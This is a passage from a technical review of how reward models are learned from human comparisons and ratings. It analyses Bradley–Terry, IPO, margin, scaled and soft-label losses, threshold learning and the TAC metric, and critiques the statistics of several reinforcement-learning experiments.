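Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer embedding can reduce the embedding loss but increase the agreement cost, and in their experiments the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. But a richer embedding that keeps every distinction a coarser one makes can reproduce every reward function available to the coarser one. The lowest attainable total therefore can't rise, and the agreement cost can increase only by as much as the embedding loss falls. A real optimum at an intermediate size must have another cause, such as incomplete training or limits on the rewards. Their lower bound assumes such limits.

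### Pooled annotators

Cycles are an extreme result of mixing people with different preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that influences an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied or a passing mood.

They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. This is because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average. They also add a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the order. In the example with the 55% majorities, A wins 55% of its comparisons on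 average and B wins 70%, which is why B came first.

The Borda count doesn't measure how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value when they read about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average. But 80% of the answers favour leaving it out, so minimising the comparison loss gives the response without it a reward that is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher.

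The loss ranks responses by their average value if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same, reasonably regular distribution for every response. In general, no algorithm can recover this ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are. Least-squares regression on reported values would recover the averages themselves, which is an argument for ratings. But it requires annotators to share a numerical scale on which one person can report −1 and another 20, and three grades don't provide that.

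Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each response, to show where people or criteria disagree. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data. When they scored each response by the bottom end of its estimated distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they didn't use the bottom end, the same model's rate was 32.1%, higher than the ordinary model's.

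Their method treats a person's values for two responses as independent draws, although someone who likes one response may well like similar ones. Comparisons of two responses can't correct this assumption. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that, for normally distributed values, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise preferences. Asking people to pick the best of three responses removes the ambiguity, except for shifts and a common scale.

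Populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise comparisons. If half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But nobody in the divided population would pick B as the best of the three, whereas a third of the annotators in the other population would.

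### Preferences without noise

If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry loss falls forever as the gap grows, much as the ordered logit has no finite best fit for error-free ratings. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out what this does to the trained language model. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, and the best policy is then

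π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With an infinite gap, the probability of y′ is zero whatever τ is, so the penalty stops working.

Small samples cause the same problem. If the true preference is 80%, three independent comparisons all favour the better response 51% of the time, and the observed preference is then 100%. With a single comparison per pair, as in most data sets, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%. Reward gaps then stay finite because the network has to treat similar responses alike, training stops early or large rewards are penalised.

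Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think ordinary reward models still work because training leaves them underfitted. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lacks this protection. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, replacing the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with τ ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Their alternative, IPO, replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself. The value of a response is then its probability of beating a randomly drawn one, which can't exceed 1. Take two responses that the reference model writes equally often, with τ = 1 and opponents drawn equally from both:

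| Preference for y | Odds of writing y after training, Bradley–Terry | Odds of writing y after training, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.35 to 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1.65 to 1 |

When the opponent is drawn uniformly from all responses, IPO's value for a response is its Borda count, with the response itself included as an opponent. So IPO does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model, but it still ranks a response favoured by a majority that cares little above one that a minority badly needs.

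### Graded comparisons

Asking annotators how much better a response is should provide the missing information about distances. They might rate it "negligibly better", "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". Whether these ratings help depends on how the loss uses them, and three common losses use constants that a developer picks by hand.

The margin loss, introduced with *Llama 2* (2023), is −ln σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the lead of the chosen response and m is larger for stronger grades. For a pair that annotators decide in favour of y with probability p, and with the same m for every answer, the best gap satisfies

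p σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) σ(m + Δ)

With p = 0.75 and m = 1, the solution is Δ = ln(e + √(e² + 3)) ≈ 1.78, where the Bradley–Terry loss gives 1.10. The margin doesn't stretch all gaps by the same factor:

| Preference | Gap, Bradley–Terry | Gap, margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 |

If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they prefer A to C 90% of the time. The corresponding reward gaps add up, since 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20. With the margin, the best gap is 1.78 for each 75% pair and 3.10 for the 90% pair, but 1.78 + 1.78 = 3.56. Wills and colleagues' triangle condition, which also applies to the best gaps of other losses that use reward differences, therefore fails here. Even when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, no rewards give all three pairs their best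 gaps under the margin loss, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that depends on which pairs are chosen.

In the tests for *Llama 2*, adding a margin to the loss improved accuracy on pairs that differed clearly, and large margins pushed the rewards towards two extremes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also found that adding a margin to all the data improved preference modelling. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can improve even if the differences between scores are distorted.

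The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight, for instance 3, 2 or 1 for progressively weaker grades. If all answers to a pair have the same strength, the weight leaves the best gap alone and acts as if the pair occurred more often in the data. If the strengths differ, the best gap becomes

Δ = ln [p w₊ / ((1 − p) w₋)]

where w₊ is the average weight of the answers for y and w₋ that of the answers against it. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the high-income majority calls leaving the grant out only slightly better (weight 1) and the low-income minority calls mentioning it much better (weight 3). The lead for leaving it out shrinks from 1.39 to ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.29. With a weight above 4, mentioning it would win. The scaled loss thus lets intensity count, at an exchange rate that the developer sets.

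*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) introduced the scaled loss and reports a score of 92.7% on the RewardBench benchmark, against 91.5% for the ordinary loss. A regression on ratings of single responses did about as well as the scaled loss, and a model trained on comparisons after the regression scored 93.7%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the scaled loss.

The soft-label loss turns each grade into a target probability. With targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from the strongest grade to the weakest, the reward gaps that minimize the loss are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The developer's choice of targets entirely determines these gaps. If annotators mean something five times as large by "significantly better" as by "slightly better", the gaps won't reflect that, even with unlimited data.

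The losses can draw very different conclusions from identical answers. Here the only grade is "slightly better", with a margin of 1, a weight of 1 and a target of 0.75:

| Loss | Gap if 75% favour A and 25% favour B | Gap if everyone favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1.10 | Infinite |
| Margin | 1.78 | Infinite |
| Scaled | 1.10 | Infinite |
| Soft label | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The soft label gives a gap of 0.51 in the divided case because the disagreement enters twice, once in the votes and once in the target, which makes the average target 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) avoids this by using the share of votes as an estimate of the target. A vote of 75% then gives a gap of 1.10 again, but this method needs several votes for each pair.

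*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model that combines a preference loss with "single-sided grading as regularization", so its training uses ratings of single responses as well as comparisons.

### Learning the thresholds instead

Afsharrad and colleagues replace the fixed constants with the ordered logit of the reward gap and learn the thresholds between grades from the data. Their most successful version assumes symmetry, so that "A slightly better" requires as large a perceived gap as "B slightly better".

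Symmetry makes it possible to separate the gap from the thresholds. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, 20% see no difference and 20% prefer B, and let ζ be the threshold between "no difference" and "A better". Then

Δ − ζ = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 and Δ + ζ = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

so Δ ≈ 0.90 and ζ ≈ 0.49. Discarding the ties and applying the Bradley–Terry loss would give 1.10. Ratings of single trajectories have no such natural zero, which is why the ordered logit for ratings leaves an additive constant free.

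Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two data sets and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The symmetric version had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 settings. Its average across all 12 was 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for the margin loss and 66.8% for soft labels. Its lead varied a lot between settings. For Llama trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench, it beat the next-best hand-set loss by 4.1 points, but in another setting it trailed the soft-label loss by 3.9 points.

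These benchmarks test only order. Testing whether the model predicts the strength of a preference comes closer to testing whether it recovers the distances between rewards. On 448 held-out comparisons with seven possible grades, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. For the hand-set losses, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds after training, and the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Learning the rewards and thresholds together evidently changes the rewards so that they agree better with the grades.

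Another of their results is harder to interpret. When the symmetric version ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two rewards was 0.50, against 3.83 for the Bradley–Terry loss, and they conclude that its errors are far less severe. But the penalty on the thresholds also limits the scale of the rewards, and shrinking all of a model's rewards shrinks its errors by this measure. A fair comparison would divide each model's average error by the typical gap between its rewards.

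Methods that learn thresholds still assume logistic noise of the same size for every pair and the same thresholds for every annotator. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about how people express the strength of their preferences. It divides the comparisons into groups, for example one per annotator, and uses only the order of strengths within each group. The strengths can come from indirect signs such as response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. When the comparisons are grouped by annotator, a slow annotator's response times are never compared with a fast one's.

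The approach resembles rMSE, which uses only the order of the grades, but it can recover more because it orders the gaps between responses. Learning that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C restricts the distances, which an order of single responses doesn't do. Under suitable assumptions, enough such facts can fix the rewards up to an affine transformation. In simulations with known rewards, the method matched the Bradley–Terry loss with 61–83% of the data. If each group contains just one comparison, there are no gaps to order, so the loss becomes the Bradley–Terry loss.

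## What the experiments show

Most experiments on rating-based methods train an agent on the learned reward and then measure its return under the simulator's built-in reward. The ratings usually come from a program that grades trajectories by their built-in returns. In those cases the built-in reward is the true reward, so researchers could compare the learned reward with it directly, but they seldom do. They mostly report how well the policy performs, and a good policy is weak evidence that a method has recovered the reward.

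### Policies can improve when the reward doesn't

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* tested its mix of cross-entropy and regression on six simulated control tasks, with two to six rating classes, 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs per setting. The mix did better than RbRL, and with a suitable number of classes, agents trained on its learned reward even earned more than agents trained directly on the true reward. The learned reward can't have been more accurate than the true one, so it must have been easier to learn from, perhaps because its scale suited the algorithm better.

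A policy can also improve without any change to reward learning. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) kept RbRL's way of learning the reward and added a term to the policy's training intended to steer the agent away from poorly rated behaviour. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the average return with three rating classes rose from 163 to 261.

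Rose and colleagues varied the settings of RbRL with simulated raters who never err. On Walker, another two-legged robot, the return with two classes stayed between 839 and 923 as the noise parameter k went from 0.1 to 10, although k strongly affects how the loss spaces the returns. On Cheetah with two classes, changing the network's activation function, which has nothing to do with the rater, raised the return from 130 to almost 300, a far larger effect than k had on Walker.

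### Ratings against comparisons

White and colleagues first compared RbRL with learning from pairwise comparisons on simulated feedback, using 1,000 answers for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped, a four-legged robot. They did ten runs per setting. More rating classes gave better policies on Walker, where five or six classes beat comparisons. On Quadruped, two or three classes beat comparisons, and more classes made the policies worse. One author then rated Cheetah clips. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, but each number of classes had only three runs.

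White and colleagues ran a user study with 20 participants. Seven worked on Cheetah, seven on Swimmer and six on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. On Cheetah and Swimmer, the policies learned from ratings were about as good as those learned from comparisons, or better. Ratings led more consistently among the three best participants on each task, but that result is less convincing because those participants were picked by their results. The Hopper participants had to teach a backflip, which the built-in reward doesn't measure, so White and colleagues judged videos of the best policies. They found that the flip learned from ratings looked more like what they had in mind.

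Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and White and colleagues conclude that ratings are more efficient. But each comparison involves two clips, so participants judged 17.4 clips a minute when comparing and 14.0 when rating. The user study also allowed only two rating classes, so a rating could convey at most one bit, the same as a comparison. The study therefore didn't test the argument that ratings are better because they convey more information.

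### Changing only the loss

The cleanest test of the RbRL loss against rMSE is the offline experiment by Kharyal and colleagues. They trained an agent on the built-in reward, stored its trajectories, and had a program grade them without error into four or six equal-sized classes. They then fitted one reward model with each loss, using the same data and training procedure, and trained a new agent on each model. They repeated this with five random seeds on three tasks, which were Reacher (a robot arm moves its tip to a target), Inverted Double Pendulum (a cart balances two linked poles), and Half Cheetah.

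The table gives the average return at the end of training and the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good.

| Task | Measure | rMSE (R4) | RbRL loss | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Final return | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 |
| Reacher | Area under the curve | −10,331 | −18,864 | 0.053 |
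| Inverted Double Pendulum | Final return | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | Area under the curve | 441,943 | 206,677 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | Final return | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 |
| Half Cheetah | Area under the curve | 282,021 | 75,385 | 0.015 |

The main text states that R4 led to faster learning or a higher final return on every task, with p below 0.03. The table doesn't support this for Reacher, where the lower of the two p-values is 0.040. Accepting a significant result on either measure also makes a false positive more likely. The usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and both of Reacher's p-values are above that. Still, all six differences favour R4, and some are large.

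Theory also favours rMSE in this setting, because the grades contain no noise. The experiment agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm the mechanism. If the RbRL loss did worse because it pulled the returns within each class together, a plot of learned against true returns would show flat steps. Kharyal and colleagues drew such plots for three of their online tasks, from a single run each, and R4's learned returns broadly rose with the true ones. They didn't measure how well the distances matched.

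### Six tasks with feedback during training

In the online experiments, a simulated rater graded 50-step segments while the agent learned. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and with three methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA). The table shows final returns averaged over five runs.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
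| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 doesn't differ significantly from RbRL in final return or learning speed on either Quadruped task. On the other tasks its lead is often very large, but the two methods differ in more than their loss. R4 also collects more of its feedback early, chooses segments by their predicted return and changes the rating classes during training. On walker-walk, for example, its simulated rater sorts the first 40 segments into 16 ranges of return and later ones into 10.

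Kharyal and colleagues tested two of these differences, R4's feedback schedule and its way of choosing segments. R4 did about as well without them on two of three tasks, and the other methods didn't improve when they used R4's schedule. These two features are therefore less likely to explain R4's lead. The changing classes could still explain it, since a finer scale puts more pairs of segments in a known order.

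The p-values for the final returns also look too small. On walker-walk, R4 had a mean return of 737 (standard deviation 173) and QPA had 627 (standard deviation 199). The paper reports p = 0.005, but a test on five runs per method would give about 0.4. The published value is consistent with a test on about 50 values per method, as are those for the two Quadruped comparisons with RbRL. The test probably treated several evaluations from each run as independent.

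The p-values for learning speed are consistent with five runs. Kharyal and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.0125 because they compare R4 with four methods on each task. At that threshold, R4 learned significantly faster than all four only on humanoid-stand, although they count three such tasks in the main text. R4 learned significantly faster than RbRL on walker-walk, cheetah-run and humanoid-stand. Its final returns on these tasks are also significantly higher than RbRL's if each run counts once.

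### More classes and wrong grades

Varying the number of classes gives contradictory results for RbRL. When Wu and colleagues went from three classes to six, its return rose from 633 to 798 on Walker and fell from 454 to 200 on Quadruped, which matches what White and colleagues saw. But Rose and colleagues, with k = 1, got a return of 149 on Quadruped with two classes and 478 with six.

With noise-free ratings, splitting a class in two can only add information about order. But these experiments divide the range of returns evenly, so the boundaries move whenever the number of classes changes. If returns run from 0 to 1, two classes separate a trajectory with a return of 0.4 from one with a return of 0.6, while three classes put both in the middle. A fall in performance therefore needn't contradict the theory, and White and colleagues suspect that their choice of boundaries is the cause. On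 Reacher, Kharyal and colleagues found that the number of classes greatly affected RbRL's results but hardly affected R4's.

They also tested wrong grades, using the offline version of Inverted Double Pendulum, where R4 and RbRL reach similar final returns without noise. They moved the grades of a randomly chosen share of the trajectories one class up or down, with equal probability. R4 with 80% of the grades moved did about as well as RbRL with 10% moved.

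The theory of noisy ratings explains the R4 half of this result fairly well. Suppose a grade at the end of the scale stays there when the noise would push it off. With four classes and 80% noise, the mean grades of the true classes are then 0.4, 1, 2 and 2.6. The classes are equal in size before the noise is added, so all four grades remain equally common, and with exact ranks the correct order of the classes still minimises the expected rMSE. The reward network also had only ten hidden units, which makes it hard for the network to memorise individual mistakes.

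RbRL's result is harder to explain. The grades don't follow its noise model, because every trajectory in a class is equally likely to get a wrong grade, so the errors carry no information about distance. That explains why RbRL gains nothing from the noise, but not why it fails so soon. With fixed boundaries, its expected loss for a trajectory is lowest where the average predicted class midpoint equals the mean midpoint of the grades. For four equal classes and 80% noise, those means are 0.225, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.775, which are still in the right order. The cause may be the boundaries that RbRL recomputes during training, its normalisation, or the large penalty for each misgraded trajectory. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

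### Measuring agreement between rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) comes closer to measuring recovery. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it to check a reward function against a person's preferences without training an agent. For every pair of trajectories, it compares the order under the reward function with the order the person gave. If P pairs agree and Q disagree, then

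TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function and Y₀ those that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 a complete reversal. Without ties, TAC is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a score of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs agree.

In the paper's example, a car's reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward function's ranking matches human preferences on the other five pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

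The gamble makes this score depend on the distances between returns as well as their order. If the crash were worth −100, the gamble's expected return would be −1, and all six pairs would agree. When the list contains only single trajectories, any monotone transformation of the returns leaves TAC unchanged, so even a perfect score establishes only the order of those trajectories.

Kharyal and colleagues used TAC in this second way, to compare learned rewards with the built-in reward that produced the simulated feedback. TAC needs careful interpretation when the feedback is ratings, because reward functions that agree with every rating can have different scores. Suppose 100 trajectories fall into four classes of 25, and a reward function agrees with every rating. If its order within each class is random, its average TAC against the true returns is 0.76, and if it reverses the order within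 every class, TAC is 0.52. If it gives all trajectories in a class the same return, TAC is 0.87, higher than for random ordering, because the formula penalises ties less.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid-stand | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

R4 has the highest score on two of the three tasks. On the third, cheetah-run, it scores well below all three comparison methods, yet its policy earns 748 compared with 464 for PEBBLE's. RbRL's scores on cheetah-run and humanoid-stand are close to what random rewards would get.

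Part of the explanation may be that Kharyal and colleagues scored each method on the trajectories its own agent produced during training. Some sets of trajectories are much easier to rank than others. For example, suppose a reward function correctly orders any two trajectories whose returns differ by more than 100 and orders all other pairs at random. Its average TAC is 0.81 on trajectories with returns spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, but 0.25 if the returns are spread evenly from 650 to 850. An agent that soon performs well and continues to do so produces many trajectories with similarly high returns, so a reward function can score lower because it trained its agent well. The scores in the table would be comparable if all the methods had ranked the same trajectories.

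A common set doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land on a pad, and the researchers scored each result against the same expert's preferences. Agents trained on one participant's weights, which had a TAC of 0.68, never landed on the pad, while agents trained on another's, which had a TAC of 0.62, always did. The two reward functions gave the same weights to leg contact, crashing, landing safely and the distance to the pad, but the unsuccessful one penalised tilting more heavily and also penalised using the engines. Small penalties of this kind can add up over a flight and make a different policy optimal while hardly changing the ranking of the recorded flights.

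TAC is still useful for choosing between reward functions. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. They picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% when they also saw the TAC scores. In the Lunar Lander study, agents trained on the three reward functions with a TAC below 0.5 never landed on the pad, while those trained on the two with the highest scores landed on it at least 99% of the time. Muslimani and colleagues advise including qualitatively different behaviours among the trajectories, since a narrow set can leave errors on other behaviours undetected.

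### Ratings from people

Of the eight people in Kharyal and colleagues' user study, seven watched 159 Reacher clips each and six watched 115 Hopper clips each. They chose how many rating classes to use and could skip a clip if they were unsure. The researchers trained five reward models for each person, using 100 of that person's ratings per task.

People used between 4 and 12 classes, and the sizes of the classes were very uneven. That could have hurt R4, which samples by class. R4 nevertheless did better than RbRL on both tasks:

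| Task | R4 | RbRL | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, final return | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 trained on human ratings also did only slightly worse than R4 trained on simulated ones. This is good evidence that the method works with real people, but weaker evidence about whether it recovered their reward or the built-in one. The returns in the table are calculated from the built-in reward, while the instructions to participants described quality differently. For Reacher, the instructions asked for slow, controlled movements that stay near the target. For Hopper, they reserved the highest ratings for several hops in a row without a fall. If participants consistently followed their own standards, a method that recovered those standards exactly might earn a lower built-in return than one that didn't.

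In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues reused these ratings to compare two other losses. They turned each person's grades into pairs, leaving out pairs with equal grades, which gave an average of about 9,900 pairs per person for Reacher and 5,700 for Hopper. One loss was the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other, Soft-TAC, is a smooth version of TAC:

1 − y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), averaged over the pairs

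G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns, y is 1 if the first trajectory has the higher grade and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between G₁ and G₂. As α goes to infinity, the loss approaches 0 for each correctly ordered pair and 2 for each wrongly ordered pair. In that limit, if the ratings are noise-free, the order-consistent reward functions minimise the loss, as they do for rMSE.

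Agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC earned −23.3 on Reacher, compared with −30.6 for the Bradley–Terry loss (p = 0.055), and 1,011 on Hopper, compared with 991. Agents trained on the built-in reward did much better, earning −3.5 on Reacher and 2,540 on Hopper. Soft-TAC's result on Reacher is close to R4's, and even the Bradley–Terry loss did better there than RbRL. The two studies used different numbers of ratings and different evaluations, so these comparisons are only suggestive. They fit the idea that using only the order of the grades matters more than the choice of order-based loss.

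Another experiment in that paper shows how much the choice of loss can change the learned reward. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers fixed every weight of a reward function except the one for progress along the track. They learned this weight from 1,429 comparisons, in which the faster lap always won. The Bradley–Terry loss set it to 0.5 and Soft-TAC set it to 7.0. The fixed weights prevented the model from fitting some of the pairs, and under the Bradley–Terry loss their strong influence cancelled that of the other pairs. Agents trained with Soft-TAC's weight were about seven seconds faster per lap, so 7.0 was more useful. Soft-TAC still didn't recover a true weight, because the comparisons recorded only which lap was faster, not how much speed should count relative to the other terms.

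### The missing experiment

None of these studies both varies the rater's noise model and measures how far the learned reward is from a known one. The theory makes its most specific predictions about such an experiment. The RbRL loss should pull the returns in each class together when the grades contain no noise, but recover relative distances when the grades follow the noise model it assumes and k and the boundaries are correct. rMSE should recover only order in both cases.

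Such an experiment would need no human participants. A program could take a known reward, generate grades from several kinds of rater and use each loss to learn a reward from many grades per trajectory. The researchers would compare the learned and true returns on the same trajectories, after removing differences in scale and additive constant. Muslimani and colleagues avoid measures of distance between reward functions because these require the true reward, which designers of real tasks don't know but researchers choose themselves in a simulation.

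Fang and colleagues came closest by using simulations to check what a model had learned against known values, but they used only normal noise and didn't test RbRL or rMSE. An experiment on these two losses should also report whether the policies improve along with the rewards. If RbRL recovered distances well from its own kind of noise but still produced worse policies than rMSE, the cause would have to be the policy's training or the rewards for behaviour that nobody had rated.
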